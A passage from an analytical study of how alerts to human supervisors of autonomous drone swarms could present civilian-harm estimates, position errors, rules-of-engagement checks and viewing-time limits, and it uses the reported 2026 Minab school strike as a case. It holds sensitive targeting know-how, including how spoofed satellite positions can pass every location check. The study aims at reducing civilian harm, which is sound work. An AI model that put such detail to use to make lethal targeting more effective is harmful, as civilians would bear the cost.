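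That check is quick, but it depends on the estimate of the truck's position. The single-camera method described earlier could be wrong by 20 m at a distance of 400 m, which might place the truck 50 m from the farmhouse when it is really 30 m away. The alert would then show no building in the danger area. A cautious designer would widen each zone by the possible error.

Nobody can work out in advance who will be in the farmhouse at 14:10. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009, an earlier edition) allowed analysts to use images up to 90 days old, or up to 180 days old if there was no sign of change. An image that old can show that the house exists, but not whether its residents have come back.

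### One average, several possible farmhouses

Suppose a drone saw no sign of life at the farmhouse 40 minutes ago. The staff estimate a 90 per cent chance that it is still empty, an 8 per cent chance that the family of four has returned, and a 2 per cent chance that 20 neighbours are sheltering there. The table multiplies the number of people inside by the casualty factor of 0.25.

| Who is in the house | Chance | People inside | Average number harmed |
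|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| The family | 8% | 4 | 1 |
| Sheltering neighbours | 2% | 20 | 5 |
| Average of all cases | – | 0.72 | 0.18 |

An alert that reads "expected harm: 0.2" makes an attack that could harm 20 people at once look almost harmless. The same alert would appear for an attack with an 18 per cent chance of injuring one passer-by and no risk to anyone else.

The same casualty factor can also describe two different risks. A factor of 0.25 could mean that the blast always harms a quarter of the people inside, or that one time in four the house collapses and harms everyone. Both give an average of 0.18, but in the second case the attack has a 0.5 per cent chance of harming all 20 neighbours. If a swarm made 100 attacks next to houses like this one, the chance that at least one attack harmed everyone in the house would be about 39 per cent.

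The average number of people harmed also changes as the last observation gets older. If there is a 15 per cent chance each hour that people come back, and nobody leaves again, the house has about a 10 per cent chance of being occupied after 40 minutes and a 73 per cent chance after eight hours. With the same mix of family and neighbours, the average rises from 0.18 to 1.3. An alert could read "house assumed empty" in both cases.

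### What the alert could show

| Format | Example for the farmhouse | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single number | "Expected harm: 0.2" | Gives no sign that 20 people might be inside |
| Range | "Harm: 0–20, most likely 0" | Looks much the same for many houses |
| Coloured band | Green, "LOW" | Depends on a limit that the supervisor can't see |
| Circle on the picture | A ring 40 m from the truck | Makes everything outside the ring look safe |
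| Key assumption | "House assumed empty; last seen 40 min ago" | Omits how many people could be harmed |

A coloured band is probably the quickest way to read the estimate, but in a veto system it would give the supervisor very little information. If attacks with high estimates go to senior officials for approval, every alert the supervisor receives will be green. The colour would reassure the supervisor without helping them tell sound attacks from bad ones.

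The circle has the advantage of directing the supervisor's eyes to the people and buildings at risk. It has to be on the wide view, because the close view covers only 35 m on either side of the truck. The supervisor also needs to know what its edge means, because under the level 3 standard a person standing just outside could still have nearly a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. With ten people there, the chance that at least one is seriously wounded could approach 65 per cent. The official radii are deliberately generous, so the real risk is probably lower, but a crowd just outside the circle should still worry the supervisor. The danger also depends on direction. Most of a warhead's lethal effects travel forwards, so a drone approaching from the farmhouse side would put the people in the house at less risk than one flying towards it.

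The key assumption gives the supervisor something to check. A supervisor who reads "house assumed empty" can look for an open door, a parked car or washing on a line, but can't tell from "0.2" alone what to look for. The software could choose which assumption to show by changing each one in turn and recalculating the estimate. If a different wall type raises the farmhouse figure from 0.18 to 0.3, while the family's return raises it to 1, the alert should show the assumption about the family. The software should also consider how likely each change is, because otherwise it would always choose the one that raises the estimate most, however unlikely.

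For the farmhouse, a good alert might combine the ring with two short lines: "House assumed empty; last seen 40 min ago" and "If occupied: 4–20 people inside". The average can stay in the log. The Joint Chiefs of Staff already require analysts to tell commanders about the assumptions and uncertainties behind the measures that reduce harm, either in words or on the graphic. The supervisor needs the same information in a much shorter form.

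### Why the number can't settle proportionality

Proportionality also depends on the expected military advantage, which the estimate doesn't cover. If the truck is carrying ammunition, destroying it achieves more, but the secondary explosions, which analysts leave out of the estimate, could also harm more people. If nobody knows what the truck is carrying, both the advantage and the harm are uncertain.

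The armed forces that use these estimates acknowledge this limit. The American instruction lists "how many casualties?" and "are they excessive?" as separate questions. The Joint Staff briefing *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009) leaves the proportionality analysis to commanders. France's joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), presents the estimate as a tool to support decisions rather than a restrictive framework.

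The American instruction also warns against using the method as the only reason to delay an attack on a lawful target. A supervisor who sees an estimate of harm but nothing about the truck's value has little else on which to base a decision. This is another reason for the alert to show the target's value and the commander's limit on harm.

That limit has to be precise. A supervisor told "no civilian casualties" doesn't know whether a small chance of harm is acceptable. Suppose the commander instead forbids attacks with more than a 5 per cent chance of harming anyone. An attack with an estimate of 0.18 could break this limit or stay within it, depending on how the blast causes harm. If the blast always harms a quarter of the people inside, the chance of harm equals the 10 per cent chance that the house is occupied, and the attack breaks the limit. If the house has a one in four chance of collapsing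 and harming everyone inside, and otherwise no one is harmed, the chance is 2.5 per cent and the attack is within the limit.

### Estimates compared with the harm found afterwards

There appears to be no published error rate for these estimates. According to Defense Daily's *U.S. Collateral Damage Estimation Process Could Benefit from Real-World Data*, a 2010 study for the Joint Staff recommended checking them against real-world data, and a 2018 follow-up co-written by Larry Lewis repeated the recommendation. Such checks could show whether commanders are giving up attacks because the estimates are too high, or accepting more harm than they realise because the estimates are too low. The Pentagon says that the process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes.

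Checking the estimate is difficult because the worst outcomes are rare. If none of 100 attacks near houses harms a large group of people, the chance of such harm could still be as high as 3 per cent per attack. Investigators would need records of many more attacks, including those where the estimate was zero, and someone would have to find out what happened to the people in each house.

The United States has recently cut back the staff who might do this. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) reports that the centre shrank from about 40 people to nine during 2025. A project to build a shared data platform on civilian harm also ended, which stalled work on a central record. In Britain, *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm while it plans autonomous targeting.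 Without such records, a force can't tell whether its table of occupants is wrong, and software will repeat any error in the table at every house.

### Software or a hurried human

The case for automated estimates is strongest when the alternative is a spoken estimate from the field. A forward observer under fire may forget a barn or mistake 30 m for 50 m. Software can measure the distance to every mapped building, use the right radius for the warhead and compare several directions of approach in well under a second. It can also analyse each building separately, which human analysts often avoid because it takes longer. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* suggests that AI could make target vetting faster and more accurate, giving commanders more confidence that they can keep civilian harm low.

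Recent work supports the claim about speed. According to DOT&E, the official estimation software now follows the 2024 edition of the method. The Department of War also reports that its civilian protection centre developed a layer of civilian information for Maven, the American forces' AI-enabled command software. In an army exercise, an AI assistant cut the time staff needed to validate such information by 97 per cent. At that rate, an hour's work would take about two minutes, a large gain for planners but still far longer than a veto window. The report gives no figure for accuracy.

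Software has no comparable advantage in determining who is inside a house. Cameras can help detect people outdoors, but failing to find anyone is weak evidence that nobody is there. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that someone is standing in the farmyard, and the software detects a person at 400 m half the time, as Johnson's observers did. If it finds nobody, that chance falls only to 11 per cent. The alert should therefore not present "no people detected" as "no people present".

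The software could also detect people and then wrongly exclude them from the estimate. In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional account based on existing technology, a drone's software labels four people loading trucks as "military-aged males" because of their size and gait. If an estimation program treated that label as proof that they were fighters, the estimate would omit four possible civilians. The alert should therefore also mark people the software has classed as fighters, so that the supervisor can question the label.

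Speed also allows many small risks to build up unnoticed. If twenty drones announce attacks beside twenty similar farmhouses, each alert may show an expected harm of 0.2 people, rounded from 0.18, while the expected total is 3.6. A commander who accepted that risk for one truck may not have accepted it twenty times in ten seconds. The swarm should therefore keep a running total and stop announcing attacks that proceed unless vetoed once the total reaches a limit the commander set for the whole mission.

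## Location and rules-of-engagement checks

Software can test several limits, including a cap on total harm, before alerting the supervisor. If the truck fails any test, the swarm should drop the attack without sending an alert, as it should have done with the white pickups at Swarm Forge. Any truck the supervisor sees has therefore passed every test, and the obvious way to show this is a column of green ticks.

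### What software can check

| Check | What the software compares | What a pass can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted area | The truck's estimated position and a boundary on a map | The truck may be 5 m inside the boundary or 5 km inside |
| Protected sites | The truck's position and the entries on the no-strike list | A school that opened after the last review isn't on the list |
| Friendly forces | The truck's position and the latest positions that friendly units reported | A patrol may have moved since, or its radio may have failed |
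| Target type | The classifier's label and the types the commander permits | The label may be wrong |
| Time limits | The clock and the hours the commander set | The drone may hit the truck after permission has ended |
| Authority | The attack and the powers of the commander who approved the mission | The commander may have known nothing about this truck |

Most of these tests are simple. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, contrasts older weapons such as the Patriot missile system, whose IF-THEN rules engineers can trace, with learned systems, whose behaviour in new conditions nobody can reliably predict. A boundary check uses rules of the older kind and always gives the same answer for the same inputs. But the inputs to these tests can be wrong. The target-type check takes its label from a neural network, and the boundary check relies on a person to draw the boundary correctly,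 just as the drone in the Swedish test relied on a human-drawn map.

Small choices in the code also affect the results of these checks. The software should test whether permission to attack will still be in force at the expected time of impact. If permission ends at 14:10:15 and the alert appears at 14:10:00, a check of the current time passes, but the drone needs 20 seconds to reach the truck and would hit it five seconds too late. If the no-strike list stores a 60 m long school as a single point at its centre, a truck 45 m from that point could be only 15 m from the nearest wall.

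The authority check establishes that someone of the right rank approved the mission, but not what that person knew, so a tick beside "authority" doesn't by itself demonstrate control. The AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn made the same point about approval buttons at a congressional hearing, as reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). She said that people who give the final approval often lack the information, time or ability to challenge a system's recommendation.

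### Rules that need judgment

Rules of engagement often let soldiers use force against someone who shows hostile intent, meaning they are about to attack. A driver who speeds up towards a checkpoint may be attacking it, may not have seen it, or may be rushing someone to hospital. Software can measure the car's speed and direction, but the rule depends on what the driver intends to do.

A programmer could replace the rule on hostile intent with a measurable test, such as "faster than 40 km/h within 100 m of a checkpoint". The test may be useful for triggering a warning, but an alert that reads "hostile intent: confirmed" would be false. An alert that reads "Approaching checkpoint at 55 km/h" reports what the software measured and leaves the supervisor to judge intent.

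Surrender raises the same difficulty because people give up in many ways. They may raise their hands, lie down, or leave their weapons in a vehicle and walk away. A program that recognises raised hands is still useful if the swarm uses it only to stop or delay an attack. The drone should break off or circle when the program detects raised hands, but the alert should not display a tick beside "no surrender" when the program detects nothing, because it recognises only the gestures in its training data.

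Management by exception, in which an attack goes ahead unless the supervisor vetoes it, is poorly suited to rules that permit an attack only because someone shows hostile intent. A human has to conclude that the intent is hostile first, so the swarm should wait for consent before attacking. If the target is a truck that qualifies as a military vehicle, the force may attack it without judging the driver's intentions, and the supervisor watches for a reason to stop.

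### How a position error affects the checks

Engineers often describe the accuracy of a position by its 50 per cent error radius, the radius of a circle around the displayed position that contains the true position half the time. Suppose the radius for the truck is 20 m. An error of this size is easy to make, since a compass error of three degrees shifts the displayed position of an object 400 m away by 21 m.

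If the errors are circular normal, meaning that they follow the same bell curve in every direction, the chance that the true position lies more than a distance *d* from the displayed one is:

chance = 0.5^((*d* / *r*)²)

Here *r* is the 50 per cent error radius. If the map shows the truck 30 m from the farm building (*d* = 30 m) and *r* = 20 m, the chance that the truck is more than 30 m from its mapped position is 0.5^2.25, or about 21 per cent.

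Those errors can point in any direction, so most of them don't put the truck next to the building. If the building has a long straight wall facing the truck, there is a 12 per cent chance that the truck is really within 10 m of the wall and a 28 per cent chance that it is more than 40 m away, which would put the building outside the warhead's danger radius used earlier.

Only position error perpendicular to a straight boundary can make a truck appear on the wrong side of it. The table gives the chance that a truck shown inside such a boundary is really outside it.

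| Displayed distance inside the boundary | Chance that the truck is outside |
|---|---|
| 10 m | 28% |
| 20 m | 12% |
| 30 m | 4% |
| 40 m | 1% |

All four trucks would get the same green tick. To keep the chance of a wrong pass to about 1 per cent, the software should require a margin of 40 m, twice the error radius. That margin is enough only if the errors centre on the true position, which they don't if the classifier has mistaken a van for a truck.

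The distance between two moving objects is even less certain. If a friendly patrol's reported position also has an independent error radius of 20 m, the error radius for its position relative to the truck is 20 × √2, or 28 m. The error in that relative position exceeds 30 m about 46 per cent of the time.

At the farm, the drone can avoid much of this uncertainty because the truck and the building are in the same picture. An error in the drone's own position shifts both by the same amount, so the gap between them doesn't change. At six pixels to the metre, a 30 m gap seen from the side covers about 180 pixels. A gap running away from the camera looks shorter, so the software has to correct for the angle. If the picture gives 30 m and the map gives 50 m, one of them is wrong and the attack should wait. This method doesn't work for the edge of the permitted area, which exists only on the map.

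### A tick or a margin

Green ticks for passed checks have the same weakness as the green band for civilian harm. Every alert that reaches the supervisor has them, so they don't help the supervisor tell one alert from another. The margins by which the checks are passed are more informative because they differ from truck to truck.

| Check | Tick | Margin, error and age |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted area | ✓ | 30 m inside; 4% chance outside; position 1 s old |
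| Protected sites | ✓ | Nearest listed site 640 m; area last reviewed 2021 |
| Friendly forces | ✓ | Nearest patrol 300 m; position 4 min old |
| Time limits | ✓ | Impact 50 min before permission ends |

The patrol in the third row could be the most urgent problem. Soldiers walking at 1.5 m a second cover 360 m in four minutes, so they could already be beside the truck. A supervisor who saw only "300 m" would probably think the patrol was far enough away. A few seconds matter for the truck, which at 50 km/h would cover a 30 m margin in just over two seconds.

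A supervisor can't read four such lines for every attack and still study the picture. The software could divide each margin by the largest error or movement possible, then show only the check with the lowest result. The patrol has a margin of 300 m and could move 360 m, which gives 0.83. The boundary has a margin of 30 m and an error radius of 20 m, which gives 1.5, so the software would show the patrol check. Someone has to choose the worst case for each check, and a designer who assumed that patrols never move would again hide the problem with the patrol.

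Each check also needs a third result, "no data", besides pass and fail. If the no-strike list has no entries for the district because nobody has surveyed it, a search finds no match and a poorly written program displays a tick. "No listed site nearby" and "no data for this area" should look completely different on the screen.

### Jamming and false signals

A drone usually finds its own position from satellite navigation and works out the truck's position from there. An enemy can jam the receiver with noise that overwhelms the weak satellite signals. The drone then has to estimate its movement from motion sensors, and small errors add up. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in measured acceleration puts the drone 18 m out after one minute and 72 m out after two, because the error grows with the square of the time. An alert that still displays "position error 20 m" from the data sheet would by then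 badly understate the error.

Spoofing is worse because the drone may not detect it. The enemy transmits imitation satellite signals, and the receiver calculates a false position that looks as precise as a true one. If that position is 200 m too far east, the truck also appears 200 m too far east on the drone's map. This error may place the truck inside the permitted area and away from a listed school and a friendly patrol, so a single false position could produce three green ticks. Other drones nearby may receive the same false signals, in which case their agreement doesn't confirm the position.

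A camera gives the swarm some protection against false satellite positions. Software can compare the roads and buildings in the picture with a stored map, and if the drone sees a farm where the map shows an empty field, it should stop relying on satellite navigation. This works poorly over snow or open desert, where there is little to match. When no second source can confirm the position, the alert should replace the ticks for all the location checks with a warning, and the attack should require the supervisor's consent.

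### The Minab school strike

Old records can defeat several checks at once, much as a false signal can. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during morning lessons. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives a toll of 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while Iranian state media reported 182 dead. No drone swarm took part, and the evidence points to American Tomahawk cruise missiles. Staff had apparently chosen the target from a list the military had compiled long before the attack.

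The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials. Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that the first two stages of the military's damage assessment took less than a week and indicated that the United States was responsible. Investigators in a separate investigation reportedly submitted their report in April. As of early July, nobody had ordered the usual third stage of the assessment, a full review of the intelligence. One official told CNN that the separate investigation replaced this review, while another source said both could have gone ahead.

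#### What the target data said

Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, draws on what officials told several news organisations about a preliminary inquiry. It says the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the school as part of a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The base was a lawful target. Officers at Central Command, which ran the American campaign, reportedly used this data to set the coordinates without checking it against current images.

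The building had once belonged to the base. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried in March by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015 and the school had its own entrances by early 2016. So the label had been out of date for about ten years. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) infers that the compound entered the database well over ten years ago.

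A source cited by The New Arab said that a separate surveillance tool had detected the change, but that the information never reached the target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report, describes an analyst who noticed changes at the site years earlier, a note that the military missed, and systems that didn't share information. The two accounts may describe the same discovery.

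The most serious allegation, from CNN's sources, is that senior commanders bypassed database alerts about severely outdated intelligence on potential targets in Iran and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two sources attributed this to "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The Pentagon has not confirmed the allegation. If it is true, the commanders were warned that the data was old but did not act on the warning, so displaying a date would not have been enough to protect the school.

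#### What is known about the role of AI

American forces used AI in the campaign. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that their Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, combined radar, satellite images, intercepted communications and other data into one view of the battlefield. The system also matched targets with the units best placed to strike them. O'Connor reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with its help.

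Accounts differ on how large a role AI played in choosing the targets. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but doesn't create targets directly.

Officials told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error at Minab. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) also reports that people familiar with the campaign blamed the human analysts who build and maintain target lists. O'Connor, writing eight months later, cites media reports that mention over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. No published finding establishes that AI selected the school.

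AI could still have passed on a human error, but this is unconfirmed. Just Security reports that investigators were examining whether automated tools had repeated the old label or failed to flag it. It warns that if Maven imported the label without checking it, the software may have made an old mistake look like the result of careful analysis. For a swarm, the source of the error makes little difference, because the checks would give the same result whether a person or a program introduced the wrong label.

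#### What a reviewer could have seen

Recent satellite images showed strong signs of a school. Just Security lists a fence, three public entrances, blue and pink walls, and a sports field painted on the asphalt, and notes that the watchtowers were gone. The school had a website, according to *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, a Reuters investigation in The Business Standard, and it also appeared in Iranian business listings.

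Former military leaders told Albergotti that people would normally have rechecked the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack. A reviewer who doubted a target could have sent it for computer analysis that compares satellite images pixel by pixel, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Albergotti adds that reviewers with only outdated information who didn't compare new images with old ones had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Someone shown only a recent image might see another walled compound near a naval base, but the new fence and entrances would stand out beside an image from 2013.

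The workload probably made such comparisons less likely. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that the military had added hundreds of locations to its lists of potential targets in the weeks before the war, and that there was a large amount of intelligence on each target, some of it several years old. The number of reviewers isn't public, but a single team reviewing 1,000 targets in 48 hours without a break would have had less than three minutes for each.

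Even so, they apparently had far longer than a supervisor with a veto would have. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, and the supervisor in the truck example already has seven and a half. A day or two was apparently not enough at Minab, because extra time helps only if the reviewer has other information to compare with the label.

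#### One wrong entry, several passed checks

Suppose a swarm's software had used the same entry to attack the school building. The target-type check would pass because the entry describes a military building. The no-strike check would also pass if the no-strike list had no separate entry for the school. The estimate of civilian harm would be low because the software would calculate it for a naval base with few civilians. The supervisor would see three ticks, all based on the same mistake.

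Human checks can also rely on the same source. American doctrine includes military lawyers in targeting, but as Just Security points out, a legal review based on the old label would not have uncovered the error. A second officer reading the same entry would not have caught it either. This danger long predates Maven. In 1999 American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because they relied on an outdated map.

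An alert should therefore group checks by source. "Three checks passed, one source: target database, site last reviewed 2013" takes little longer to read than three ticks and gives the supervisor a reason to stop the attack. The date has to be when someone last examined that site, because a database updated this morning may contain thousands of entries that nobody has looked at for years.

Albergotti argues that AI would have been less likely to make the mistake at Minab because it can compare far more images and records than human analysts can. This is plausible, and a swarm's own cameras could detect playground markings or a crowd of children before an attack. But if the accounts of the surveillance tool are right, the military already had a system that detected the change, and the information never reached the people choosing targets. Better detection would then not have helped without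 a connection to the target database. Larry Lewis, the civilian-harm specialist who co-wrote the 2018 study of American estimates, told O'Connor that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up errors from unchallenged assumptions. He added that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

The alleged bypass suggests that a warning on the screen is not enough. If the data on a building is older than a limit set before the mission, the swarm should not attack it without a recent image and a human's approval. Commanders may sometimes have good reason to override the limit, but the alert should then read "age limit overridden", with the time and the name of the person responsible. Otherwise the supervisor could take a tick to mean that someone had checked the data when the check had been deliberately skipped.

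The checks also have to run again before every further attack on the same place. Three missiles hit the Minab compound. Just Security reports that the principal moved pupils to a prayer room after the first one and that the second hit that room. Investigators have not yet publicly established whether anyone reassessed the target between impacts. After a first explosion, a swarm's cameras might show children running from a building listed in the database as a barracks, so checks passed for the first alert should not count for the next drone.

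## What a person can take in within seconds

An alert about the truck could contain a close-up picture, a wide picture, a range for the probability that the truck is military, and several lines about the farmhouse, the road closure and the nearest patrol. Any of these might give the supervisor a reason to veto the attack, but he or she has only a few seconds to take them all in.

### The time budget

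The earlier figure of seven and a half seconds assumed a supervisor who was waiting for the alert with a finger near the button. Research on automated cars gives an idea of how quickly busy people respond. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) cites a simulator study by Gold and colleagues in which drivers busy with another task took half a second on average to look up after a warning, and one and a half seconds to get their hands on the wheel. Some drivers will have been slower. A supervisor may also have to find the new alert among older ones and lift a safety cover off the button.

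| Step | Ready supervisor | Busy supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Alert travels to the screen | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Supervisor notices it and looks | 1.0 s | 1.5 s |
| Supervisor reaches for the control and presses it | 0.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Order to stop travels to the drones | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Left of the ten seconds for looking and judging | 7.5 s | 6.0 s |

These figures are assumptions, as are a link that loses no messages and a screen that shows only one alert. If each fixation (a pause of the eyes on one spot) takes 0.3 seconds, including the jump to the next, the busy supervisor's six seconds allow 20 fixations on pictures. If the supervisor spends the six seconds reading instead, at four words a second, which is ordinary for an adult, they allow 24 words. Splitting the time evenly allows ten fixations and 12 words, with no time left to think about either.

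The lines suggested so far for the truck come to nearly three times that many words.

| Line in the alert | Words | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| House assumed empty; last seen 40 min ago | 8 | 2.0 s |
| If occupied: 4–20 people inside | 5 | 1.25 s |
| Road closed: contradicted, two cars seen since noon | 8 | 2.0 s |
| Nearest patrol 300 m; position 4 min old | 8 | 2.0 s |
| Occupants and cargo: unknown | 4 | 1.0 s |
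| Military: 28–68% | 2 | 0.5 s |
| Total | 35 | 8.75 s |

Practice would help, because a supervisor who has seen "House assumed empty" fifty times will skip to "40 min". But numbers and unfamiliar warnings probably take longer to read than ordinary words, and the supervisor still has to look at the picture.

Searching the wide picture thoroughly would also take more than six seconds. The eye sees sharply only across about two degrees, or roughly 2 cm on a screen 60 cm away. Suppose the wide view is 30 cm across and shows the truck from directly above. The ring marking the warhead's 40 m danger radius is about 11 cm across, and looking directly at everything inside it takes at least 28 fixations, or eight and a half seconds. The drone's slanting view would flatten the ring and reduce this number. Vision outside the sharp area also picks up movement and strong contrast, so the supervisor would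 probably notice someone running across the yard, but would be much more likely to miss someone in a brown coat standing still against a brown wall.

If the swarm announces twenty attacks at once, the supervisor's six seconds allow 0.3 seconds per truck, or one fixation each. Giving each target six seconds in turn, plus a second and a half to switch to each new alert, would take two and a half minutes. Approving twenty attacks one at a time took a little over three minutes in the earlier example, so the veto loses most of its speed advantage if someone looks at every target.

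### Fast recognition and slow checking

Lu and colleagues cite a finding that people can grasp the gist of a scene after seeing it for 20 milliseconds. A supervisor could probably tell at a glance that the picture shows a vehicle on a road beside a building. But to check whether the vehicle has the roof hatch that distinguishes the army's trucks from local ones, the supervisor has to take several deliberate looks and compare what they see with what they remember about both kinds of truck.

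People can miss a lot when they only glance at a medical image. Oestmann, Greene and colleagues (*Lung lesions*, 1988) showed four observers the chest radiographs of 40 patients with subtle lung cancers, 40 with obvious ones and 40 healthy people. The observers saw the images for a quarter of a second, one second, four seconds or as long as they wanted. The figures below apply when observers wrongly reported cancer in 20 per cent of the healthy people.

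| Viewing time | Subtle cancers found | Obvious cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 30% | 70% |
| Unlimited | 74% | 98% |

Reporting cancer at random in 20 per cent of the images would find 20 per cent of the cancers, so a quarter-second look was of little use for the subtle ones. Suppose ten attacks in 100 are bad and the supervisor needlessly stops 18 of the 90 sound ones, also 20 per cent. At the observers' rates, a supervisor with a quarter of a second to look would stop seven of the ten bad attacks if the signs were obvious and three if they were subtle. With unlimited time, the supervisor would stop nearly all ten if the signs were obvious and about seven if they were subtle.

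Detection fell considerably once the viewing time dropped below four seconds. A supervisor with six seconds to study one picture would fall below that level if they spent half of the time reading, leaving three seconds for the picture. The observers' task was also easier in some ways, since they were looking for one kind of abnormality in a still image. Even with unlimited time, they missed 26 per cent of the subtle cancers, so a longer veto window can't fully make up for a faint picture.

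*Effect of observation time on the perception of details in x-ray pictures*, a German experiment from 1988, found much less effect of time than the cancer study did. The perception of detail didn't change until the viewing time fell below one second, and the drop at half a second was negligible. At a tenth of a second, people needed about twice the contrast to compensate. The results may differ because finding a tumour requires a search through the ribs and blood vessels, whereas seeing a detail in a known place doesn't. If so, a mark that shows the supervisor where to look saves a lot of time, but only for whatever the software has detected.

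In *Chest "gestalt" and detectability of lung lesions*, Oestmann, Greene and colleagues (1993) describe both a fast overall response that relies on learned templates and a slower systematic scan. They rotated the radiographs to disturb the templates without removing anything from the image. A drone's picture may disturb a supervisor's templates in the same way, because few people are used to seeing ambulances from above and behind. Radiologists learn what a normal chest looks like from thousands of images with nearly the same layout. Supervisors would need similar practice with drone images of the vehicles they are likely to see, although settings such as farmyards vary far more than chests do.

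Looking directly at something doesn't guarantee recognising it. *Detection or decision errors?* tracked the eye movements of people searching for early lung cancer and found that they had looked directly at most of the nodules. A supervisor could likewise look at a dark shape by a wall without realising that it was a person. An eye tracker could help a force find out which parts of an alert its supervisors don't look at, but it couldn't prove that they had understood the rest.

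### How long a moving scene takes

The supervisor also has to understand movement on the farm road. Lu and colleagues tested this with 34 drivers aged 20 to 31, who watched animated clips of a three-lane motorway as if from the driver's seat. Each clip showed four or six other cars, some visible only in the mirrors, and lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each of 24 clips, the participants placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked each as slower than their own car, faster, or the same speed.

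Lu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between 7 and 20 seconds of viewing in how well people judged the number of cars, or between 12 and 20 seconds in how well they judged the cars' positions. Judgments of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds. The table shows how much judgments improved from one viewing time to a longer one, as the average gain divided by how much the gain varied between people. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

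| Longer viewing | Number of cars | Positions | Relative speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 s | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| 3 to 7 s | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 7 to 12 s | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 12 to 20 s | −0.07 | −0.19 | 0.78 |

The levelling-off at seven seconds is uncertain. The gain in counting cars between the 7-second and 20-second clips had a medium effect size (0.54), but it was not statistically significant after a strict correction for 15 comparisons. Each participant saw only four clips of each length, and some traffic scenes were much harder than others, so chance may explain part of the uneven pattern.

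People probably take longest to judge speed because they have to find the cars before they can follow them. Eye-tracking data support this, since participants divided their attention about equally between the road and the mirrors in the first few seconds, then looked more at the road and shifted their gaze less often. Speed matters for a veto because it can determine whether a car on the farm road will reach the truck before the drone does. Software is better suited to measuring this, and it could display a line such as "car reaches truck in 9 s" so the supervisor doesn't have to estimate it.

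Participants were poor judges of whether they had seen enough. Those who said they lacked time or found the task difficult didn't perform significantly worse than the others. In a pilot study, seven people pressed a key when they felt ready to take over the car, generally within 12 seconds. To choose a safe veto window, a force has to count how many bad attacks supervisors stop, because asking them how long they need only measures how comfortable they feel.

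If the motorway times applied to the farm road, the busy supervisor's four seconds of delays would add to them. The last column assumes the same drone as before, which flies at 20 m a second and accepts no orders closer than 200 m.

| Judgment | Viewing time | Veto window | Distance of drone at alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many vehicles there are | 7 s | 11 s | 420 m |
| Where they are | 12 s | 16 s | 520 m |
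| How their speeds compare | 20 s or more | 24 s or more | 680 m or more |

If the alert comes earlier, the supervisor starts with a worse picture. At 680 m, the truck is about eight pixels across in the wide camera's image, and a person is fewer than two. By the formula used earlier, the supervisor would have an 11 per cent chance of identifying the truck and a 16 per cent chance of noticing the person. The supervisor could still use the first seconds to learn the layout of the road and buildings, which are large enough to see, then check for people as the picture sharpened. A drone that circled at 400 m would avoid this problem.

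### Drivers who take back control

Studies of automated cars also test people who haven't been watching. Lu and colleagues describe one by Mok and colleagues in which few drivers given two seconds' warning got safely past a hazard, while those given five or eight seconds did considerably better. Gold and colleagues found that drivers given five seconds' warning braked and steered more abruptly than those given seven.

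But a driver can avoid a collision without being fully aware of the scene. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (2016) measured whether drivers anticipated hidden hazards, such as a pedestrian who might step into the road. The drivers worked on another task for more than a minute without looking at the road, then took over 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hazard. A comparison group that drove the whole way detected nearly 40 per cent more hazards than drivers given four seconds. According to Lu and colleagues, drivers needed at least eight seconds to match the comparison group.

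The drivers' warning time includes the time they took to notice the alarm, so the comparable period for the busy supervisor runs from when the alert appears on the screen to the last moment to reach for the button. In a ten-second veto window, that period would be seven and a half seconds, which is just short of what the drivers needed, even if checking a target were no harder than looking for pedestrians.

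The supervisor's task is probably harder than the driver's. Drivers know what roads look like and can see nearby cars clearly, whereas the truck in the alert is 14 pixels across. Lu and colleagues point out that their participants mostly had to perceive the other cars, without working out what the cars meant for safety. A supervisor has to decide whether the truck is military and whether the expected harm is acceptable. The participants in the experiment were also alert, had no other task and knew that questions would follow. The researchers therefore think the experiment may underestimate the time people need.

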